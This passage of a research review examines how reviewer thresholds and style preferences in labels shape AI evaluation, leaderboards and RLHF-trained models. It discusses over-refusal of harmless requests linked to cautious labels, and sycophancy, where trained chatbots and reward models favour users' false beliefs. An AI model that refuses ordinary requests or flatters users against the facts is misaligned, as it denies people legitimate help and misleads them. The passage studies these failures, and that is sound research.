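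- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to its code and the ability to run tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and disagreements and uncertain cases went to further review. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.

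OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. It had recommended the benchmark only in February, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

The difference of 49 tasks does not show which review had the right threshold. The engineers may have needed less evidence to call a task broken. They may also have noticed real faults that the agents missed, or seen faults that were not there. The engineers raised at least 49 false alarms if 200 tasks are broken, and the agent-assisted review missed at least 49 broken tasks if the true number is 249.

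The engineers had some reason to flag tasks readily. They were reviewing tasks that a filter had already marked as suspicious, and they could consult the pipeline's analysis after forming their own view. A lower threshold for flagging is sensible when most items in a batch are likely to be bad, but it can still produce more false alarms among the sound ones.

Engineers and agents disagreed most about tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents. Few test suites cover everything, so reviewers have to decide how much coverage is enough, and differences in their thresholds probably matter most here.

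"Cautious" and "conservative" are ambiguous unless the reader knows which mistake the reviewer is trying to avoid. OpenAI describes the agent-assisted labels as "conservative" because they probably undercount the problems, but a safety team might use the same word for a reviewer who flags anything doubtful.

An engineer could settle many of these cases without relying on any reviewer's threshold. A test is too strict if the engineer can write a solution that follows all the instructions and still fails, and it covers too little if an incomplete solution passes. Trying to write such solutions for a sample of the disputed tasks would show which review was more accurate. It would also be useful to check a sample of the 445 tasks that the filter passed, since neither review examined them and some may be broken too.

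### Do cautious labels make models refuse harmless requests?

AI models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, because they resemble dangerous ones. Developers call this over-refusal, and cautious labels are an obvious possible cause. In the batch from the first table, 63 percent of the items that a neutral reviewer flags are sound, compared with 75 percent for the cautious reviewer. If developers train a model to refuse whatever the cautious reviewer flagged, three quarters of the examples it learns to refuse will be harmless.

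This is a reasonable argument, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (OpenAI, 2024) comes closest. It compares a model trained on human safety ratings with models trained on rewards based on written rules, partly to test whether the rules can improve safety while preventing over-refusal. For the human ratings, experienced annotators followed detailed guidelines to score four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7.

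Even a clear difference in refusals between these models could not show that the annotators' thresholds caused it, because the methods differ in several ways, including who or what does the scoring and how much safety data there is. The human safety ratings made up only about 1 percent of the reward model's data. Over-refusal can also come from guidelines that tell annotators to prefer refusals, in which case the annotators are correctly applying a policy that is too cautious.

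It is plausible but unproven that cautious reviewers lead to models that refuse too many harmless requests. A direct test, which no one has yet run, would change only the reviewers' threshold for labeling a reply harmful. Two groups of similar reviewers would label the same replies under the same guidelines, but one group would lose pay mainly for missed harms and the other mainly for false alarms. Researchers would use known-answer items to check that d′, which measures how well reviewers distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones, was about equal in both groups. They would then train one model on each set of labels and compare how often the models refuse harmless requests.

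### When the whole pool is too strict

Severity adjustment can correct for a reviewer who is stricter than the others, but it can't detect that all of them are too strict, because the zero point of the severity scale is arbitrary. If every reviewer becomes one unit more severe, all the scores fall just as they would if every answer were one unit worse. A model that sets the average severity to 0 will then give the same severity estimates as before and a lower quality estimate for every answer.

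Majority voting removes only some of the false alarms. If five reviewers judge each item independently, their majority wrongly flags about 3 percent of sound items when they use the neutral threshold and about 17 percent when they are cautious. If the cautious reviewers all react to the same alarming words, their false alarms fall on the same items, and the majority's rate stays close to the 31 percent of a single cautious reviewer.

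Dawid-Skene can sometimes correct independent false alarms, much as it corrected for missed positives in Beskorovainyi's simulations, but it can't correct false alarms when reviewers raise them on the same items.

Detecting a shift in the whole pool requires an outside comparison. Sachdeva and Boudol used a scale based on human ratings to set the hatefulness of 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people, and the difficulty of the ten questions. They held these values fixed while estimating the severity of the nine language models. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median human reviewer. Comparing the models only with each other would have made some of them look reluctant to do so.

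Such a comparison shows how much two pools differ, but not which is right. The human reviewers may have labelled too little as hate speech, or the models too much. Test items with known answers can settle this only for matters of fact. If the dispute is about how offensive a comment must be before a platform removes it, whoever chooses the test answers also sets the threshold.

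## Which writing styles do reviewers favour, and when is that an error?

Reviewers tend to share a preference for longer answers, bold text and a friendly tone, though most of the measured effects are modest. The preference is hard to interpret because a longer or better organised answer is often more useful too. Whether these preferences are errors depends on what the label is meant to record.

### Three ways to detect a style preference

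The simplest way to measure a style preference is to count how often reviewers chose the answer with a given feature. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), the longer reply won in 52.9 percent of the test pairs. An earlier version of the paper used only 500 pairs, in which the rejected replies were longer on average. The standard error of such a percentage is about 2.2 points in a sample that size, so a small preference can easily disappear or seem to reverse. A larger sample reduces this error, but it can't show whether reviewers liked the length itself or the content that came with it.

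Regression with controls compares answers that differ in style but are alike in other measured ways, such as which AI model wrote them. It can mislead when nobody measured what reviewers cared about. Suppose reviewers ignore length and choose the answer with more useful points, and each point takes about 50 words. A regression that includes the number of words but not the number of points will attribute the whole effect to length.

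The third method is an experiment in which researchers rewrite an answer to change one feature and see which version reviewers prefer. This is the best of the three methods because the researchers decide which version gets the feature, but changing only one feature is difficult. For example, a rewriter can't double an answer's length without adding either padding or content, and reviewers may react very differently to the two.

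A language model that rewrites answers may also add patterns of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for making an answer vaguer and for making it more concrete at roughly the same length as the vague version. If both versions in a comparison are rewrites, the model's patterns should largely cancel out. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) handles the problem statistically, using a separate term for the changes that all rewrites share so that they aren't counted as part of length or confidence.

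### How leaderboards adjust for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that shows users two anonymous AI answers and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each AI model has a strength, and the difference between two strengths gives the log-odds that one beats the other:

ln(chance A wins / chance B wins) = strength of A − strength of B

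Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by about 174, so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A gap of 100 points then means odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64 percent chance of winning.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for four features of the answers, which were length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

ln(chance A wins / chance B wins) = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

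LMSYS divided the difference in each style feature by the two answers' combined total for that feature. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but small between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale and estimated the models' strengths and the style coefficients together.

The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and one's answer is longer by one standard deviation, that model's odds of winning are e^0.249, or about 1.28 to 1, so it should win about 56 percent of the votes. The same difference in lists would give it 50.8 percent. A model whose answers were always that much longer would gain about 0.249 × 174 = 43 points in the unadjusted ranking, and collecting more votes wouldn't remove them.

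The adjustment moved Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These shifts do not necessarily show which models were better. Each model has its own strength term, so the length coefficient comes from differences in length between answers from the same model. The leaderboard then applies that coefficient to models that always write more. If models write longer answers when they have more to say, the coefficient partly measures content, and the adjustment penalises thorough models. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may rise together.

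The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, whose data allow a partial check. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes and adjusted the model rankings for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places.

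Comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that removing the influence of presentation brought the ranking closer to external tests of capability, as it should have if presentation were mostly a distraction. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This is sensible because the raw ranking records what voters chose, and comparing it with the adjusted one shows how much the order depends on presentation.

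Adding length and language to the formatting terms raised the share of votes that the model classified correctly from 63.5 to only 64.2 percent. But when many AI models have similar ratings, a small adjustment can move one past dozens of others.

Arena still uses style terms, and it has added terms for other biases. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began correcting for a bias towards the left-hand answer in one new type of comparison in May 2026. It also corrects for a bias towards models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. In August 2025, it made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard, because style had different effects there. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

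Developers have an incentive to appeal to voters' tastes. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised its experimental Llama 4 Maverick model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Length

In the best experiment on length, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work, such as client emails and deal checklists. The researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality, so they knew which document in each pair was meant to be better. The lawyers chose that document in 66.9 percent of comparisons, but it was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of them.

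To separate the two, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with a new version of the weaker document. The new version was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the original weaker one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the original weaker one had 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

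Yang and colleagues divide the original advantage into a part that goes with length, *L*, and a part that goes with everything else, *Q*:

- Before the change: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3
- After the change: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 points and *Q* = 7.0 points, so about two thirds of the advantage is associated with length. The 95 percent interval for *L* runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points.

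Some of the 13.3 points may reflect better quality rather than bias. Completeness was one of the six qualities the researchers varied, and a model that has to write twice as many words will probably cover more of the relevant material. Yang and colleagues accept that they cannot separate length bias from real quality. In the original comparisons, they also found no evidence that a bigger gap in length made the longer document more likely to win. A clearer test would compare two long versions, one with extra substance and one with padding.

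The result also weakens the case for collecting direct comparisons instead of rubric scores. When the same group of lawyers scored AI-written documents of this kind with a rubric, the better document scored higher only 54.2 percent of the time, whereas it won 66.9 percent of direct comparisons. But if neither document had an advantage in length, the better one would win an estimated (70.3 + 43.7)/2 = 57.0 percent of direct comparisons on the repeated pairs. Much of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from length, although length may have helped the better document under the rubric too.

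LLM judges differ in how they treat length, so developers need to test the particular judge they use. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher and a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for which model wrote it. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 showed no overall preference for length on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known preferred answer. When the lengths clearly differed, GPT-6 picked the longer answer 49.4 percent of the time, and the longer answer was the preferred one in 49.9 percent of those pairs. Its accuracy was about the same when the worse answer was less than half as long as the better one (90.7 percent) and when it was at least twice as long (91.7 percent).

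### Lists, headers and bold text

The French votes show how much an estimate for one kind of formatting depends on which other variables are in the regression. The table gives the increase in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. The last column uses a slightly smaller set of votes.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
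| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

An 11 percent increase in the odds would give the answer with more bold text 52.6 percent of the votes in an otherwise even contest. The final estimate for lists corresponds to 50.4 percent of the votes and is not statistically significant.

Readers may still care whether an answer uses lists. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and more bold text, so the regression cannot reliably separate the effects of length and formatting. The estimate for length, an 8.3 percent increase in the odds, has the same problem. One of the vocabulary measures in the full regression automatically falls as an answer gets longer, so it probably absorbs part of the effect of length.

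The association with bold text was much weaker when people voted after several turns of conversation. Perhaps these users read more closely and relied less on appearance. But users choose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or tastes from the start.

### Confident and friendly tone

Reviewers' preference for confident answers is more worrying than their preference for formatting because confidence can affect judgments of fact. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking and colleagues used language models to produce answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors reviewers perceived.

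Later arena studies have mostly measured other features. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, list confidence among the qualities that may win votes when answers contain similar information, but they don't estimate its effect. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, studied friendliness by using a language model to sort Chatbot Arena answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and comparing how often each won votes.

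Very positive answers beat neutral ones 63.7 percent of the time, and neutral answers beat negative ones 63.9 percent of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54.0 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them, which made a harsh tone part of a good answer.

These win rates don't account for which model wrote each answer, so friendly answers may have won partly because better models wrote them. In a regression that adjusts for this, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and 0.238 for length. The comparison may understate the effect of tone. If Chen and colleagues scaled tone by its standard deviation, a rare tone could have a small coefficient even if it strongly affected the few votes where it appeared.

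An answer can be made friendlier without changing what it claims, but making it more confident often changes the claim. "This rash is harmless", for example, rules out a doubt that "this rash is probably harmless" leaves open. A reviewer who prefers the first may have overlooked a real doubt, or may rightly think that the second hedges too much. To show that confidence leads reviewers into error, researchers need items for which the evidence settles how certain the answer should be.

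### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. They also sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that repeated the user's mistake over a correct one. Termignon and colleagues count sycophancy among the well-documented biases in preference data but do not measure it in the French votes.

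A leaderboard's regression can adjust for an answer's length or formatting more easily than for its agreement with the user. Software can count words, but measuring agreement requires identifying what the user believes and whether the answer supports it. The risk that voters favour answers for agreeing with them may be greater on an arena than in paid labelling, because the person voting is usually the person who expressed the opinion.

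How often reviewers choose agreeable answers is weak evidence of error by itself, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. A better experiment would keep the answer the same and change the user's opinion. For example, one group of reviewers could see a user who believes that antibiotics cure colds, and another group could see a user who doubts it. Both groups would then judge the accuracy of the same answer, that antibiotics do not work against cold viruses. Any consistent difference between the groups' judgements would be an error, because the user's opinion doesn't affect whether the answer is accurate.

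### Familiar phrasing

Researchers can measure how familiar a text is by how easily a language model predicts it. The model reads one token at a time and assigns a probability to the next one. The text's surprise score is the average of −ln(probability) over all its tokens. The score is 0.69 if the model gives every token a 50 percent chance, and 2.30 if it gives every token a 10 percent chance.

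In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues reported that reviewers tend to prefer text to which a model assigns higher probability, which they call typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that this tendency holds even when the responses are equally correct and persists with more preference data.

Equally correct answers can still differ in other ways. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) notes that deliberately improbable text is often defective, so reviewers who reject it may partly be choosing the text that makes more sense. Measures of surprise can also mislead, because the first few tokens of a text are hard to predict without context, which makes short texts look unusual. One story, consisting only of the word "Silence", had a surprise score of 6.2. Nik Khah and Bahreini avoided this problem by having the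 model read the writing prompt first.

The French votes show a somewhat different pattern. More varied vocabulary within each stretch of 50 words went with 16.8 percent higher odds of winning, the clearest association with language in that study. The two findings are compatible, because a writer can avoid repeating words and still use conventional phrases. But together they suggest that people don't simply prefer familiar writing.

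In their own experiment on LLM judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small models through successive stages of training. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged stories by the other family. Training made the models' own stories more predictable, but when they judged which story was better, their preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point, though the increase may have been as large as about five points for the most different pairs. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length.

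### When a preference becomes an error

A good objection to treating any of these preferences as bias is that readers can prefer a style because it makes an answer more useful. Six numbered steps for taking a medicine, for example, are easier to follow than the same steps in a dense paragraph. Adjusting leaderboard scores for lists would remove credit for part of what makes that answer good.

The objection holds for only some labels. A practical test is to imagine changing only an answer's style and ask whether the correct label should change too. If it should not, but reviewers' labels change anyway, their style preference has caused an error.

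| What the label should record | Should style affect it? | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer users will choose | Yes | Reviewers like lists more than users do |
| How easy an answer is to follow | Yes | A friendly answer scores higher but is no easier to follow |
| Whether the facts are right | No | The same facts pass more often in a list |
| Whether the advice is safe | Only if it changes what readers would do | The same advice scores higher with padding |

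Problems arise when developers collect a label for one purpose and use it for another. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer and tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of a rubric. Those preferences may accurately record which answers appealed to the people or models that judged them, but they would be a poor way to choose a safe medical chatbot.

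Asking reviewers separate questions about accuracy and presentation helps, but may not be enough. Yang and colleagues point to the halo effect, in which a reviewer's overall impression of a piece of work influences the score on each criterion. Developers can reduce this effect by showing fact-checkers every answer in the same plain format, as long as the original formatting carries no information.

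Evaluators can also measure directly how much style affects accuracy labels by having one group of reviewers check the facts in the original answers and a similar group check rewrites that state the same facts in a different style. Suppose 80 percent of the originals pass and 86 percent of the rewrites do. With 200 independent labels for each version, the standard error of the six-point difference is about 3.7 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 labels for each, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the same difference would be strong evidence that style had affected the labels.

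## How do trained models inherit reviewers' preferences?

Reviewers' choices usually influence a chatbot through a reward model, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Random mistakes in the labels mostly weaken the preferences that the reward model learns, but when many reviewers share a preference, the model learns to reward it. Training the chatbot on the reward model's scores can then turn a slight preference into a strong tendency.

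### Random mistakes and shared tastes

Suppose a share *p* of reviewers truly prefer answer A to answer B, and chance flips a share *e* of all labels. A wins if a reviewer prefers A and the label survives, or if a reviewer prefers B and the label flips:

observed share = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

If 10 percent of labels flip, a true preference of 70 percent for A appears as 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 66 percent. A's lead shrinks, but A still wins at any flip rate below one half.

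A shared taste has a different effect. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, like the leaderboards described earlier, so the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that reviewers choose the first. If reviewers all like comforting answers, this taste adds a constant to the log-odds whenever only one of the answers is comforting:

observed log-odds = true log-odds + taste

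In the example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strained reviewers chose the comforting answer 3 percentage points more often. If the two answers are equally good, this raises the comforting answer's chance of winning from 50 to 53 percent, which corresponds to a taste of 0.12 in log-odds.

| Would choose the comforting answer on its merits | With 10% random flips | With a shared taste of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
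| 30% | 34% | 32.6% |
| 48% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 53.0% |
| 70% | 66% | 72.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 95.5% |

Random label flips move every figure towards 50 percent but never past it. The reviewers' shared taste raises every figure, and in the second row it makes the worse answer win.

Collecting more labels reduces random error but not the effect of reviewers' shared tastes. Suppose reviewers compare comforting and plain answers of equal merit, and their taste for one style shifts the log-odds by 0.12. With about 280 labels, chance alone typically shifts the log-odds by about the same amount, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. With 28,000 labels, the typical chance shift falls to 0.012, but the shift from taste is still 0.12. The developer then has a very precise estimate of what reviewers prefer rather than of the answers' merit.

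*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports experiments in which some training labels were deliberately replaced with random ones. A reward model trained on clean labels averaged 84.3 percent on RewardBench, and accuracy declined only gradually as the share of random labels grew.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove a related guarantee. If a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, ideal training improves the chatbot even when the sizes of the score gaps are wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover shared tastes, which can reverse the ranking. Their model of label errors assumes that the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on what the answers are like. They mention a reviewer who always favours GPT-4's answers, but that reviewer's errors would depend on which answer was GPT-4's, wherever it appeared.

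Real labeling errors also vary by prompt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and it estimates that 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a common dataset of human preferences, are noisy. If these were uniform random flips, a 70 percent preference would appear as 54 percent. When the flip rate varies between pairs, each pair's winner stays the same as long as fewer than half of its labels flip. But the sizes of the gaps are distorted, so a clear win on a confusing prompt can look narrower than a modest win on an easy one.

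Inconsistent reviewers may also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent reviewers changed the majority's harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Smaller panels give noisier results, so chance probably explains some of these changes.

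### How training magnifies a small tilt

When developers train the chatbot, they usually reward it for high scores and penalise it for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models multiplied by a number that sets its strength. For any two answers to the same question, the ideal result of this trade-off is:

trained odds = starting odds × e^(score difference / penalty strength)

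Suppose the starting model gives the comforting answer half the time, and the reward model scores that answer 0.12 higher purely because of the reviewers' taste.

| Penalty strength | Odds of the comforting answer multiplied by | Share of comforting answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.02 | About 400 | 99.8% |

With a penalty strength of 1, the chatbot reproduces the reviewers' 53 percent. With weaker penalties, its percentage rises far above theirs, because training favors higher scores and even a small lead counts. The penalty's strength matters only relative to the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten. Real training also tends to stop short of this theoretical result.

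The same formula shows why random label flips do less damage than systematic preferences. If reviewers prefer the better answer 70 percent of the time, the score gap is 0.85. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and even starting odds, the trained chatbot favours the better answer by about 4,800 to 1. Flipping 10 percent of the labels reduces the gap to 0.66 and the odds to about 760 to 1, so the chatbot still nearly always gives the better answer. By contrast, a preference for longer answers as strong as the 0.249 LMSYS measured among Arena voters would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 12. A shared tendency to choose cautious labels would have the same kind of effect, although no one has tested that directly.

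Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference labels, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO relies on the same formula, so in the ideal case a taste that reviewers share has the same effect.

### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this mechanism makes a chatbot agree more often with users' false beliefs. Each possible answer has a weight of e^(score / penalty strength). Training increases agreement if, among the starting model's answers, those that agree with the user's false belief have a higher average weight than those that correct it (a positive covariance between agreement and weight).

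For example, suppose a user believes that unused muscle turns into fat, and the starting model agrees 30 percent of the time. If agreeing answers score 0.12 higher and the penalty strength is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 3.3, and the trained model agrees about 59 percent of the time. If the starting model agreed only 0.1 percent of the time, the same training would raise this to just 0.3 percent. A model that is already confident of the facts is therefore much harder to push into agreement.

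Average scores don't always determine whether training increases or reduces agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the other time. The agreeing answers have the higher average score, 1 against 0.5. With a penalty strength of 5, they also have a slightly higher average weight (1.22 against 1.17), so agreement increases. With a strength of 1, the few high-scoring corrections raise the correcting answers' average weight to 15.7, against 2.7 for the agreeing answers, so agreement falls.

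Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to reviewers. They average the log-odds that reviewers choose the agreeing answer across all pairings of an agreeing answer with a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes reviewers exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average score whenever this average is above zero. If the model fits only roughly, the average has to exceed a margin for error.

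Counting how often agreeing answers win isn't enough to predict whether training will make a model agree more. Suppose they win 60 percent of the time in nine tenths of the pairings but only 1 percent of the time in the rest, where agreement is dangerous. They win 54 percent of the time overall, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so weak training would reduce agreement.

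The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each question and scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

They also tried best-of-*N* selection, which generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As *N* grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward model gave higher scores to agreement and decreased on the others. The theory predicts this, but the test is not demanding, because the same reward model was used to sort the questions and pick the answers. In a separate comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the model it started from.

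The experiments measured reward models and chatbots but not the labels used to train them, so the link to reviewers remains untested. The researchers also told the model to be supportive when it wrote the agreeing answers, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have scored these answers higher for their encouraging style rather than for the agreement itself. They conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes a prompt and labels the answers, but this is also untested.

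Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the muscle example, the right amount is 0.12, which brings agreement back to 30 percent. They prove that this is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that stops training from increasing agreement. The correction doesn't remove sycophancy the model had before this training, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. They did not test it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

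### Tastes that reward models exaggerate or invent

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined how closely reward models' preferences match people's preferences and the models' own training labels. It covered five traits: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreeableness and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to add a trait, then rewrote the results to remove it, producing 100 pairs per trait. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions needed expert knowledge.

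Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4 percent of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for people. They mostly agreed with people on structure, choosing the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time.

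Some of the disagreement is noise in the human labels. The paper measures agreement between people by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. People scored 71.9 percent on length and 74.1 percent on agreeableness, but random votes would score between about 71 and 75 percent, depending on how often people called a tie. For these two traits, the majority's choice on any one pair is therefore weak evidence, and the overall rates are a better comparison.

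To find where the reward models' preferences came from, the researchers looked at 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the collection used to train all four models. When only one answer was structured, that answer was labelled the better one 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. Most of these labels probably didn't come from humans, although the paper describes them as human choices. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists human annotators for only 13,930 of the collection's 81,973 pairs, or 17 percent. Another reward model chose the better answer in 73 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4 chose it in the rest. A preference for structured answers can therefore pass from one reward model to the next without any new human judgment.

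The researchers also measured the correlation between having more of a trait and being chosen in the rewritten pairs. It averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so on average people slightly disliked these traits and the reward model liked them. This difference in sign matters more than the difference in size, which the paper describes by calling the traits nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices. The sizes are hard to compare because random variation in people's votes pulls their correlation towards zero.

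Reward models seem to have learned a preference for structured answers, such as lists, from their labels, and the way developers use the scores then exaggerates it. A 65.5 percent preference for the structured answer corresponds to a score gap of 0.64. A reward model that learned exactly this gap would score the structured answer higher in every otherwise equal pair, so a developer who always kept the top-scoring answer would get the structured one every time.

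The reward models' preference for longer answers seems less likely to have come from the labels. Length had about the same correlation with being chosen in the training labels as it had among the human judges, who usually preferred the shorter version. Yet the reward models usually preferred the longer one, so neither set of labels explains their preference. This can happen because many different reward models fit the same comparisons equally well, however many comparisons there are, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out. The labels may not determine how a reward model should score an unusual answer, such as one rewritten only to be longer.

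The reward models' apparent preference for vagueness may have been a response to format. In the paper's example, the vague version is a series of short points with headings.

### Correcting the reward model

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes an attempt to remove the unwanted preferences with counterexamples. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given trait, used GPT-4o to add the trait to the rejected answer, and retrained the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. With 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per trait, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed.

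| Trait | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreeableness | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Retraining on the counterexamples clearly improved the reward models only on vagueness and jargon. The counterexamples always treat a trait as a fault, even when people like it. Before retraining, the models favored structure about as much as people did and agreeable answers less than people did, so weakening these preferences moved the models further from human preferences.

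Developers can also edit a reward model's internal calculations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared a reward model's activations for long and short correct answers. They treated the average difference as the direction that represents length, and removed the component along that direction before the model gave its score. In tests on five reward models, the method reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one percentage point.

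The method failed for sycophancy because reducing agreement with users who were wrong had drawbacks, such as also reducing agreement with users who were right. The five reward models favored a user's wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time, even on questions where they otherwise ranked the correct answer first.

Fein and colleagues also found that earlier corrections for wordiness had gone too far. An older reward model gave higher scores to wordy answers to maths problems. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, penalised wordiness so heavily that they scored some short wrong answers above long correct ones.

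A third approach makes the reward model's preferences visible. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 behaviours, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each answer on each behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. The researchers estimated the weights from rankings made by the models they were about to train. For Google's Gemma, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it.

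This preference would be hard to see in an ordinary reward model. In the rubric it appeared as a positive weight, which the researchers replaced with a penalty. The trained models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for a kind of text left out of training.

The rubric also blocked most of a gender bias in the labels, because it can record that an answer treats men and women differently but not which of them benefits. Gaebler and colleagues flipped a growing share of labels on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and showed it in film recommendations too. Those trained with rubric-based rewards learned very little of it.

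This evidence is promising but limited. The original rankings came from AI models, so the study did not test the method on human reviewers' preferences. A language model used as the grader can also introduce its own preferences, for example by giving lists higher scores for clarity. The researchers warn that training may exploit any behaviour the rubric omits. They also trained the chatbots on the best answers from a fixed pool, so it is unclear whether the rubric would still work in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot keeps producing new answers and is trained to score higher.

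### When removing one taste strengthens another

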